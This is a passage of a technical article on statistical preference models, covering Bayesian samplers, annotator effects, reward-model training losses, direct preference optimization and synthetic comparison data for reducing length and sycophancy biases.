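The regression step makes it easy to replace separate utilities with a formula based on features of the prompt and response, or to add effects for annotators. The gamma method also extends to features, but less naturally, because every weight must be positive. *Plackett-Luce regression* (Archambeau and Caron, 2012) builds such an extension and compares it with an older augmentation sampler for logistic models by Chris Holmes and Leonhard Held. Per unit of computing time, the older sampler was two to three times as efficient on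 small problems with two outcomes, but the gamma method was about 30 times as efficient with three outcomes. The best sampler seems to depend heavily on the structure of the data.

### Why augmentation adds no evidence

The sampler draws the waiting times, perceived gaps and Pólya–Gamma variables at random, given the labels and the current utilities, so they are not observations. Averaging over their possible values gives back the original likelihood, as both integrals above show, so the posterior is the same with or without them. Running the sampler longer reduces the simulation error, but only more labels or a stronger prior can narrow the posterior.

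Machine-learning engineers usually use "data augmentation" to mean adding artificial labelled pairs to a training set, which changes what the model learns from. Augmentation in the statistician's sense doesn't do that, and it also can't identify something that the labels leave open. Suppose an analyst gives every prompt a baseline $m(x)$ with a normal prior and fits the model to same-prompt comparisons. The sampler will run without an error and return a distribution for each baseline, but if the prior treats the baselines as independent of everything else, that distribution will be the same as the prior.

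### What a posterior adds

In the example, the curvature of the log-likelihood gives approximate standard errors of 0.57 for the gap of 0.89 between A and B, and 0.55 for the gap of 0.44 between B and C. With a flat prior on the utilities, there is still roughly one chance in five that C is better than B, even with 30 labels on three responses. Indirect comparisons reduce the standard error of the gap between A and C to 0.60, from the 0.78 that their ten direct comparisons alone would give.

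Hunter cautions against reading such standard errors too literally. Under the model, any item can by chance win or lose all its comparisons, which makes its estimate infinite, so the estimate's true standard deviation is not finite. A proper prior avoids this problem and lets the analyst keep every item.

The difference is clearest for items with few comparisons. P. Jones entered one NASCAR race in 2002 and finished fourth, while M. Martin entered all 36 and finished twelfth on average. Maximum likelihood put Jones far ahead, with a utility of 2.74 against 0.67. Caron and Doucet's posterior means were 0.11 for Jones (standard deviation 0.48) and 0.79 for Martin (standard deviation 0.17). A single good result barely moved Jones from the average, which seems right. The same problem arises on a leaderboard that adds new chatbots every week, since each new chatbot starts with few comparisons.

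Caron and Doucet also tested predictions on 65,053 chess games between 8,631 players, fitting the first 95 months and predicting the last five. A prior that pulled ratings together improved the predictions, and averaging over the posterior instead of using a single best estimate improved them further.

### Terms for annotators and prompts

A hierarchical model gives each annotator or prompt its own parameters but draws them from a common distribution. The estimates for an annotator with thousands of labels reflect her own behaviour, while those for an annotator with only a handful stay near the average.

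Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used this approach on judgements from psychiatrists. Eight of them rated five possible answers to each of 57 ambiguous clinical questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and produced 657 sets of ratings. The team converted the ratings to pairwise preferences and fitted

$$P(i \succ j \mid \text{annotator } k) = \sigma\big(c_k + \alpha_k (u_i - u_j)\big).$$

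The slope $\alpha_k$ measures how sharply an annotator separates good answers from bad ones. It is a label sensitivity that belongs to the annotator rather than the prompt. Penalties pull each slope towards 1 and each offset $c_k$ towards 0. The slopes need an anchor like this because doubling all of them and halving all the utilities would leave the likelihood unchanged.

The team checked where each model ranked the answer that the question's creator considered best. The hierarchical model always placed it in the top three, whereas plain Bradley–Terry sometimes put it last. The team calls this measure less than ideal, and it assumes that the creator was right. The offset $c_k$ is odd because, unless it is zero, the probabilities for "$i$ over $j$" and "$j$ over $i$" don't add up to one. The formula therefore makes sense only if the order of the pair carries meaning, such as which answer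 the annotator saw first. The team computed single best estimates and no posterior, so the final preference probabilities don't show how uncertain the fitted parameters are.

If annotators fall into groups with distinct tastes, a model can estimate a separate set of utilities for each group. This requires knowing which labels came from the same person. Fang and colleagues report that without this information, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not identifiable in general, although two groups can usually be told apart if there are at least five items and annotators have compared every pair.

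Prompt terms are harder to estimate than annotator terms. Several annotators can judge the same pair, which reveals their relative slopes. But low sensitivity on a prompt gives the same label probabilities as small utility gaps, so even unlimited labels on every pair of responses can't distinguish them. A hierarchical prior will still produce an estimate of $s(x)$, for instance by assuming that responses are equally spread out on every prompt, but the estimate's accuracy depends on that assumption.

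### The cost with many items

Each round of Caron and Doucet's sampler takes time proportional to the number of compared pairs plus the number of items, so it scales well, though it may need many thousands of rounds. The regression-based samplers have to factorize a matrix with one row and one column per item. This takes well under a second for 130 chatbots. For 100,000 responses, the full matrix would fill about 80 gigabytes, and a Pólya–Gamma sampler has to factorize a new one in every round. Exploiting the zeros for pairs that nobody compared can greatly reduce the computation and memory needed, but not always enough.

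Estimating fewer parameters also reduces computing time. Santi and colleagues group the people or samples that produce the rankings into clusters and the items into blocks, and give all items in a block the same strength within each cluster. They applied this to 2,617 tumour samples, where each ranking lists a sample's 500 most active genes out of 1,247. The time for one round grows only in proportion to the number of rankings and items if the numbers of clusters and blocks stay fixed.

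None of these savings helps when each response appears in a single comparison. If both strengths in such a pair have Caron and Doucet's gamma prior, the posterior probability that another annotator would prefer the same response is $(a + 1)/(2a + 1)$. That is 67% if $a = 1$ and 55% if $a = 5$, while maximum likelihood gives 100%. The labels can't be used to estimate $a$, because under every value of $a$ each response has a 50% chance of winning before the comparison is made. Getting more out of such data requires the responses to share parameters, so that a label on one pair also changes the scores of responses that nobody has compared.

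## Training a reward model on the same labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r_\theta(x, y)$. Its weights $\theta$ are the parameters that all responses share.

Engineers usually start from an existing language model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Such a model converts text into long lists of numbers, from which it normally predicts the next word. The team added a layer that turns the list at the end of the response into a single score. Training then minimizes the average, over all labelled pairs, of

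$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one she rejected. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed and the network's output in place of the utility. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for training reward models on pairs.

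The loss is 0.37 if the model already scores the chosen response 0.8 higher than the rejected one, and 1.17 if it scores it 0.8 lower. The strength of the correction equals the probability the model gave to the opposite label, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, even when those labels are mistakes.

### From one parameter per response to a network

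The step away from separate utilities is older than language models. As Sun and colleagues recount, Springall proposed in 1973 that an item's utility could be a weighted sum of measured features, or covariates. If $\phi(x, y)$ is the list of features of a response, then $u(x, y) = \theta^\top \phi(x, y)$ and

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top [\phi(x, A) - \phi(x, B)]\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. It lets a sports analyst rate a team from its squad and budget before the team has played a match.

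Suppose the features of a response are its correctness (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. A is correct and 200 words long, B is wrong and 300 words long, and the annotator prefers A. Starting from weights of zero, one gradient step of size 1 moves the weight on correctness to 0.5 and the weight on length to −0.5. The model now gives a correct response of 100 words an 82% chance of beating a correct response of 400 words. But the annotator may have chosen A only because it was correct, and not because it was shorter. Only further labels, on pairs where the better answer is longer, can separate the two explanations.

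De Soete and Winsberg replaced the weighted sum with smooth curves in 1993, and a neural network is a more flexible replacement. Sun and colleagues keep the language model's representation of the text fixed and train a small network on top of it. Wang and colleagues also train the language model, so the representation changes during training.

Fang and colleagues describe a general model in which an item's utility is a function of its features plus a term specific to that item. A reward model is the case where that term is zero for every item. As a result, two responses with the same representation always get the same score, regardless of the labels.

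### Leaderboards and reward models

Both of the main uses of preference labels rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, but they have little else in common.

| | Chatbot leaderboard | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items to score | 130 chatbots | Any response to any prompt |
| Comparisons per item | More than 26,000 on average | About one |
| Unknowns | One utility per chatbot | The weights of a network, often billions |
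| New items | No score before the first comparison | A score at once |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or a posterior distribution | Usually none, only a single score |
| Computation | A concave likelihood, with one best fit under Ford's condition | Gradient descent, with no guarantee of the best fit |

Sun and colleagues cite a result that estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ random comparisons. The training set of HelpSteer2-Preference has 6,766 pairs, and so up to 13,532 responses. Ignoring constants, estimating a separate score for each of 13,532 responses would take about 129,000 comparisons, about 19 times as many as the training set has.

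Sharing weights avoids this minimum but gives up some of the safeguards of the classical methods. Fang and colleagues review ways to put confidence intervals on classical utilities and on an item's rank. The standard reward model, by contrast, returns a score in the same form whether or not the response resembles its training data. Some newer designs treat the score probabilistically. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops one and derives Bradley–Terry from it as a special case.

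Training a reward model can also lead to infinite estimates. If the network is large enough to score every chosen response in the training set above the rejected response it was paired with, doubling all the scores always lowers the loss. Engineers therefore have to stop training early or penalize large scores.

### Convergence with one comparison per response

Sun and colleagues proved that a neural reward model can nonetheless recover the true utilities from such sparse data. Their proof rests on five assumptions:

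- A fixed and known embedding turns each prompt and response into $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the true utility depends on nothing else.
- The utility is a smooth function of these numbers. A constant $\beta$ measures how smooth, roughly by how many times one can differentiate it.
- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and very lopsided pairs are rare: the share of comparisons in which one side's chance of winning is below $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^\alpha$.
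- The network has bounded weights, most of them zero.
- Training comes close enough to the best fit the network could achieve.

Given $n$ labelled pairs, the error in the predicted preference probabilities is then at most proportional to $\phi_n \log^2 n$, where

$$\phi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}.$$

The error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with a cap on how much any single case can contribute. The bound goes to zero as labels accumulate, and the differences between learned scores approach the differences between true utilities across most of the embedding space. The bound depends on the total number of labels rather than the number of comparisons per response, because all the labels are used to fit one function.

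The error in a score gap also depends on how one-sided the comparison is. It contains the factor $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability that one response wins. This factor is 4 when the responses are evenly matched and about 100 at $p = 0.99$, so Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. The guarantee covers only the kind of pair that annotators compared, so with same-prompt labels it doesn't extend to score gaps between responses to different prompts.

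The error bound shrinks much more slowly as $d$ grows. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels if the embedding has 10 numbers. If it has 3,000, a realistic size for a language model, the multiple has more than 200 digits. The theorem shows that the method works in the limit of infinitely many labels, but it can't explain why a few thousand are often enough. The likely reason is that a pretrained language model already represents text in a way that separates good answers from bad ones fairly simply, so the remaining function is much easier to learn than the worst case.

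### Whole rankings or pairs

When annotators rank several responses to a prompt, engineers can either fit the reward model to the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce likelihood or split the ranking into pairs. OpenAI used pairs for InstructGPT in 2022. Its annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Long Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They instead put all pairs from one ranking into the same batch and averaged their losses. This also takes less compute, because the network scores each of the nine responses once instead of scoring both responses in each of the 36 pairs.

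The Plackett–Luce loss for the same ranking uses the network's scores in place of utilities, as in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026):

$$\mathcal{L}_{PL}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_\theta(x, y_j)}}{\sum_{l \ge j} e^{r_\theta(x, y_l)}}.$$

With two responses, the Plackett–Luce loss reduces to the ordinary reward-model loss. With more, it differs because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. For the three responses with utilities 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, Plackett–Luce gives the order A, B, C a probability of 0.400, while multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.377. The product is too small because independent pairs would form a cycle about 17% of the time, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

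In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan proved that both methods converge to the right weights when scores are a weighted sum of known features, and that the full-ranking likelihood uses the data more efficiently as labels accumulate. The difference is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. A ranking of nine then contains 36 pairs but carries only as much information as about 12 independent comparisons, and fitting the pairs recovers roughly 88% of that information. For a ranking of three, the figure is 96%. Breaking rankings into pairs loses little accuracy, but counting the pairs as separate labels greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

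Experiments don't clearly favour full rankings over pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarizes work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed that longer rankings can in theory make learning more efficient under the Plackett–Luce model. In their experiments, though, breaking the same rankings into pairs was faster and gave better results.

The same review credits Xu and Kankanhalli with a result that favours rankings. When annotators are nearly unanimous, a tiny change in one preference probability can imply large changes in others, and Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley–Terry. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer A to B and 99% prefer C to B. Bradley–Terry then predicts that 50% will prefer A to C. If the share preferring A to B rises to 99.9%, the prediction rises to 91%. No realistic number of labels on one pair could distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

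### Winners and losers as two classes

Developers often use a reward model only to pick the best of several responses. This requires the scores to be in the right order, but the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency and use it to justify a simpler method. They ignore the pairing and train an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. A response's score is the classifier's log-odds that it was chosen.

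Such a classifier estimates the chance that a response beats a typical opponent. In the running example, A beats B 69% of the time and C 82% of the time, so it beats one of the two chosen at random 75% of the time. Against their own two opponents, B wins 49% of the time and C wins 26%. In log-odds, these scores are 1.12, −0.04 and −1.06. The order is right, but the gaps are 1.16 and 1.02 instead of 0.8 and 0.7.

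Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, a total that also includes their tests of cross-prompt comparisons. They generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example answers). In place of annotators, they used an existing reward model. They treated its scores as the true scores and drew labels from them with a set amount of logistic noise. They then used each newly trained reward model to select the best of 500 responses to a test prompt, and measured thequality of the selected response by the original reward model's score.

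Classifiers did better overall, both as small neural networks and as decision trees. In one set of runs with 40,000 labels, the team raised label sensitivity from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but its performance dropped faster as errors increased, and classifiers did better at higher error rates. With sensitivity fixed at 1, classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

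This result is odd because the simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the loss built on that formula should be hard to beat given unlimited data and perfect optimization. The classifiers' advantage at high noise therefore probably comes from how small networks behave on limited data, and it may not carry over to a large language model whose weights all change in training. The simulated errors were also random, so the experiment can't show how either method handles human errors that favour long or confident answers.

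By contrast, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found evidence favoring a pairwise loss over a classification loss. It compared the two on identical data, using a network that scores single steps of a chain of reasoning, and the version trained with the pairwise loss wrongly approved fewer bad steps. The classifier had to decide whether a step was correct in an absolute sense, whereas Sun and colleagues' classifiers only had to recognize likely winners. The two findings are therefore compatible, but they don't establish which loss is better in general.

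### Comparisons against ratings

Annotators can also rate each response on a scale, and a network can learn to predict the rating by minimizing the squared error. Until 2024 it was hard to tell whether ratings or preferences were better, because no public dataset had both for the same responses. HelpSteer2-Preference provided both. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness, then chose the one they preferred and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

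Most tasks had at least three annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each task and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which even these three differed widely and the 22% on which the average rounded to zero. Agreement, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 for the raw judgements to 0.88 for the data they kept. The results therefore come from training on unusually clean labels.

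The team tried three losses on the comparisons. The first was the plain reward-model loss. The second subtracted the strength of the preference, $m$ (1, 2 or 3), from the score gap inside the logistic function, which pushed the network towards wider gaps for stronger preferences. The third multiplied the whole loss by $m$, as if each comparison appeared $m$ times in the data. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two responses.

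| Training | RewardBench score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength subtracted from the gap | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons differed by 0.3 points, too little to tell which is better on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The combined model did best, probably because the two kinds of data only partly overlap. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still had a consistent preference.

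The models' scores differ more than their accuracies. A model trained only on ratings gives scores that mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The team's final model, trained on ratings and then comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues warn that such scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other responses to the same prompt. A model trained only on ratings is therefore better suited to a developer who wants to discard all answers below a fixed standard.

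Some models judge both responses together instead of giving each a score. Wang and colleagues trained such models to write out which response was better, with or without reasons, and none scored above 90.0. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), however, reports better results from joint judgement than from separate scores on images of vehicles in driving scenes. A network that received both images predicted 95% of test preferences correctly, compared with 91% for separate Bradley–Terry scores. Joint judgement can in principle represent cyclic preferences, which separate scores can't, but it needs many comparisons to rank many responses.

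Developers who already have numerical ratings can train on the ratings themselves or on the differences between them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a smaller squared error on ratings also limits how often a model can put two responses in the wrong order, so the two methods partly serve the same goal.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when it is better to fit differences between ratings than the ratings themselves. They assume that a rating is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary shift that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the ratings of two responses to the same prompt removes the shift, which would otherwise distort the fit. But if there is no shift, subtracting discards useful information, especially when responses to the same prompt seldom differ in quality. In simulations,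 fitting the ratings directly worked better when there was no shift, but fitting differences worked better as the shift grew.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test on language models, with 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses to each, and ratings from three existing reward models. They trained a simple linear model on 800 of the prompts and used it to choose responses to the other 200. Fitting differences was clearly better once each training prompt had 64 or more rated responses. At 512, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available response by 10% to 24%, depending on which reward model supplied the ratings. Preference datasets usually have only two responses per prompt. Lee and colleagues used squared differences throughout and leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss.

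### Thurstone's model with text vectors

Nothing in this approach depends on logistic noise. Gurkan and Bai (2025), in *Neural Thurstone Model*, kept Thurstone's normal noise and replaced the separate utilities with a small network. A pretrained language model turns the name of each item into a vector $\phi_j$ of 384 numbers, and the item's utility is

$$\mu_j = \omega^\top \tanh(\theta^\top \phi_j),$$

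where $\theta$ and $\omega$ are weights to learn and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function. Each person who ranks the items has her own noise level, so the model can give more weight to people who know the subject. Gurkan and Bai estimated everything by sampling from the posterior.

They tested it on rankings of animals by speed, materials by hardness, and US states from west to east. Since these questions have correct answers, they could count how many swaps of neighbouring items it took to turn the model's order into the true one. For animals, the neural version needed 6 swaps on average (95% interval 4 to 8) and the classical one 8 (5 to 11). The two versions tied at 12 swaps for materials and 7 for states.

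Only the animal rankings were incomplete, since not everyone had ranked every animal. Text vectors seem to help when labels are scarce and to add nothing when every person has ranked every item, which fits the contrast between reward models and leaderboards. But the intervals overlap, and a gain in one of three small tests is weak evidence. The neural version can also place items that nobody ranked, with accuracy that Gurkan and Bai call moderate.

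### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same likelihood to the language model itself. It starts from the usual goal of training against a reward model: raise the expected score, minus a penalty with weight $\tau$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The language model that does this best gives each response the probability

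$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the score gap. Putting the gap into the reward-model loss leaves

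$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The language model now serves as its own reward model. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\tau = 0.1$ the implied score gap is $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$, and the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is only 53%. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the corresponding derivation for SimPO, a variant without a reference model, and extends it to full rankings using the Plackett–Luce model.

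This method uses the same likelihood, so it has the same weakness when each pair has only one label. The fit keeps improving as the score gap grows, so training pushes the probability of the rejected response towards zero, however large the penalty $\tau$ is. Sun and colleagues attribute a version of this objection to Azar and others (2023).

Wang and colleagues compared direct preference optimization with training against a reward model, starting from the same Llama model. On Arena Hard, a test in which another language model judges the answers, the starting model scored 55.7 and three versions of direct preference optimization scored about 53. Two methods that generate new responses and score them with the reward model reached 58.6 and 85.0. Part of the gap may come from the data, since the reward model was also trained on ratings. The best system's answers were also almost 50% longer than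 those from direct preference optimization. Wang and colleagues caution that the automated judge may not be strong enough to assess the best models.

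## Adding synthetic comparisons to the training data

Human labels are expensive, and reward models trained on them learn unintended biases, such as favoring long answers. Developers try to fix both problems by adding synthetic comparisons, which are artificial labelled pairs, to the training set. Unlike data augmentation in statistics, these pairs change what the model learns, and each one relies on an assumption about what people would have chosen.

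### Answers borrowed from other prompts

If the longer response wins 80% of the comparisons in a training set, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call features such as length "artifacts" because they have nothing to do with the prompt. Both responses in ordinary preference data always address the prompt, so it isn't always possible to tell whether annotators like an artifact itself or the quality that comes with it.

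To address this, they shuffled the dataset twice, so that each prompt had its own chosen and rejected responses plus those of two other prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, and the model has to judge every pair as answers to the original prompt.

| Pair | Number per prompt | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both responses belong to the prompt | 1 | The original label |
| One belongs, one is borrowed | 8 | The one that belongs wins |
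| Both are borrowed | 6 | Tie |

If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a rambling answer that eventually mentions Canberra may have lost its original comparison, but it wins a synthetic comparison against a lentil soup recipe written for another prompt. The recipe and a poem also written for another prompt would tie.

These rules balance out the artifacts. Every response wins four new comparisons on its own prompt and loses four on other prompts, so its length, formatting and stock phrases are equally common among the new winners and losers. In Liu and colleagues' data, the longer response won about 60% of the original pairs. Adding the eight new decided pairs per prompt lowers that to about 51%.

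Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much, so the team ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 original pairs to 2.4 million.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, and Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, later reran the method as a baseline for their own. All the results below are for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, tested on RewardBench. The overall score is the unweighted average of the benchmark's four categories, including Chat Hard, which contains the more difficult conversational tasks. The last three columns show changes in percentage points.

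| Experiment | Overall, plain (%) | Overall, with borrowed answers (%) | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, joint judgement | 80.6 | 84.2 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, joint judgement | 81.2 | 82.5 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | 83.1 | 84.4 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

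Performance improved overall and on Chat Hard every time, but the effects on safety and reasoning were positive in some cases and negative in others. Some variation is unsurprising because the three teams used different training data, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt the tie labels to a Bradley–Terry model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective.

Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a language model by direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval-2, where another language model compares answers with those of GPT-4, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, an earlier method that targets only length, reached 48.3%, so a bias toward longer answers was probably most of the problem. Dropping the ties from the training set lowered the result only to 51.7%.

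The rule for borrowed answers assumes that even a rejected response is acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This is doubtful for dangerous requests. If the rejected response explains how to make a weapon, a polite refusal borrowed from another prompt would be better, but the rule labels it worse. That may explain some of the lost accuracy on safety. The same problem arises with very hard questions, where a borrowed "I'm not sure" can be better than a confident false proof.

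### Rewriting one feature

Another method changes one feature of a response and labels the resulting comparison accordingly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) applied it to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

The team first measured how much reward models and people differ. For each feature, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They paired the two rewritten versions, which helps cancel the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair. On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The team calls this rate of disagreement miscalibration. They also measured skew, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature.

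The team made its training pairs as follows:

1. Find existing pairs in which neither response has the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it.
3. Pair the chosen response with the rewrite, and label the chosen one better.
4. Continue training the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for structure and jargon.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, which the team reports as a drop of 10.6. RewardBench scores barely changed. Results differed widely between features.

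| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and for vagueness the research team itself supplied the human judgements. For structure and sycophancy, there was probably no bias to correct. Before the training, the reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and they favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

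The label in step 3 is safe only if the added feature is a fault, even though the rewrite starts from a response that had already lost. Suppose people prefer the chosen response to the rejected one 69% of the time, a utility gap of 0.8. If a tidy list adds 1.0 to the rejected response's utility, 55% of people will prefer the rewrite, but the synthetic label will still mark the chosen response as the winner.

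Srivastava and colleagues change the features that should matter instead. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities a good answer to the question needs, such as factual accuracy, and then improves or damages an answer on one of them. The improved version wins, or the damaged one loses. Clearer answers may also become longer, however, so the model could still learn to reward length. To prevent this, the team also places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The loss for a tie with score gap $\Delta$ is

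$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. A model that rewards length for its own sake would pay a penalty here, because the difference in length remains when neither answer is relevant.

Models trained with this recipe scored 87.8% on RewardBench with joint judgement and 85.5% with Bradley–Terry, ahead of both the plain models and the borrowed-answer models in the same experiments. Some of the gain may come from what Gemini had already learned about answer quality. When a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B, did the rewriting, the joint-judgement score fell to 85.2%, still 4.5 points above the plain model.

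Rewrites often change more than intended, so developers have tried safeguards. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed editing rules instead of letting a language model rewrite freely. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) keeps a rewrite only if a second language model confirms the intended label whichever response is shown first. Real user behaviour still seems to help. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that pairs containing it were 92% accurate, compared with 83% for purely synthetic pairs.

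### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues measure how well a response reflects its prompt and include that measure in the training loss, without creating new preference pairs. They reason that a response that does what the prompt asks should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt.

A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses text as a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, first encodes the response. A simple linear decoder then predicts the prompt's own numerical representation from that list. Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that the quirks of individual responses would tend to average out. The squared prediction error is the alignment score $s$, and a lower value means a closer match. The reward-model loss becomes

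$$-\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $c$ marks the chosen response, $r$ as a subscript the rejected one, and $k$ sets the strength of the effect. If the chosen response matches the prompt better, $s_c - s_r$ is negative, and the network has to produce a wider score gap to reach the same loss. If it matches worse, the network needs a smaller gap.

The decoder ranked a chosen response above a longer or more sycophantic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time, but above the rejected response only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as a sign that the score adds information the preference labels lack. It also means that relevance alone could not predict which of two on-topic answers people would prefer.

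Accuracy on RewardBench, weighted by the number of tasks, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for borrowed answers. These figures are for the best-performing value of $k$, so they may overstate the method's benefit. Given two versions with the same content, the plain model picked the shorter one 24.6% of the time and the new model picked it 48.0% of the time. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though Lu and colleagues switched off the extra term in about 7% of cases to protect refusals, which look off-topic. They also warn that the score can reward an answer that is relevant but false.

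### What wrong labels do to the scores

Random errors shrink the estimated utility gaps between responses but don't change which response ranks higher. If 69% of people prefer A and a synthetic labeller flips one label in five at random, A's share drops to 61% and the estimated gap falls from 0.80 to 0.46. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose a language model biased towards long answers picks A only 20% of the time and supplies 110,000 labels alongside 45,000 human ones. If every pair in the training set resembled this one, A's overall share would be 34%, and the estimated gap would be −0.65.

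Those dataset sizes come from an experiment by Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), on 110,000 labels by Gemini 3 Flash for other pairs from the same site, or on both. The human labels alone gave the best predictions. The Gemini labels alone gave poor ones, and combining the two sets improved on the Gemini labels but not on the human labels.

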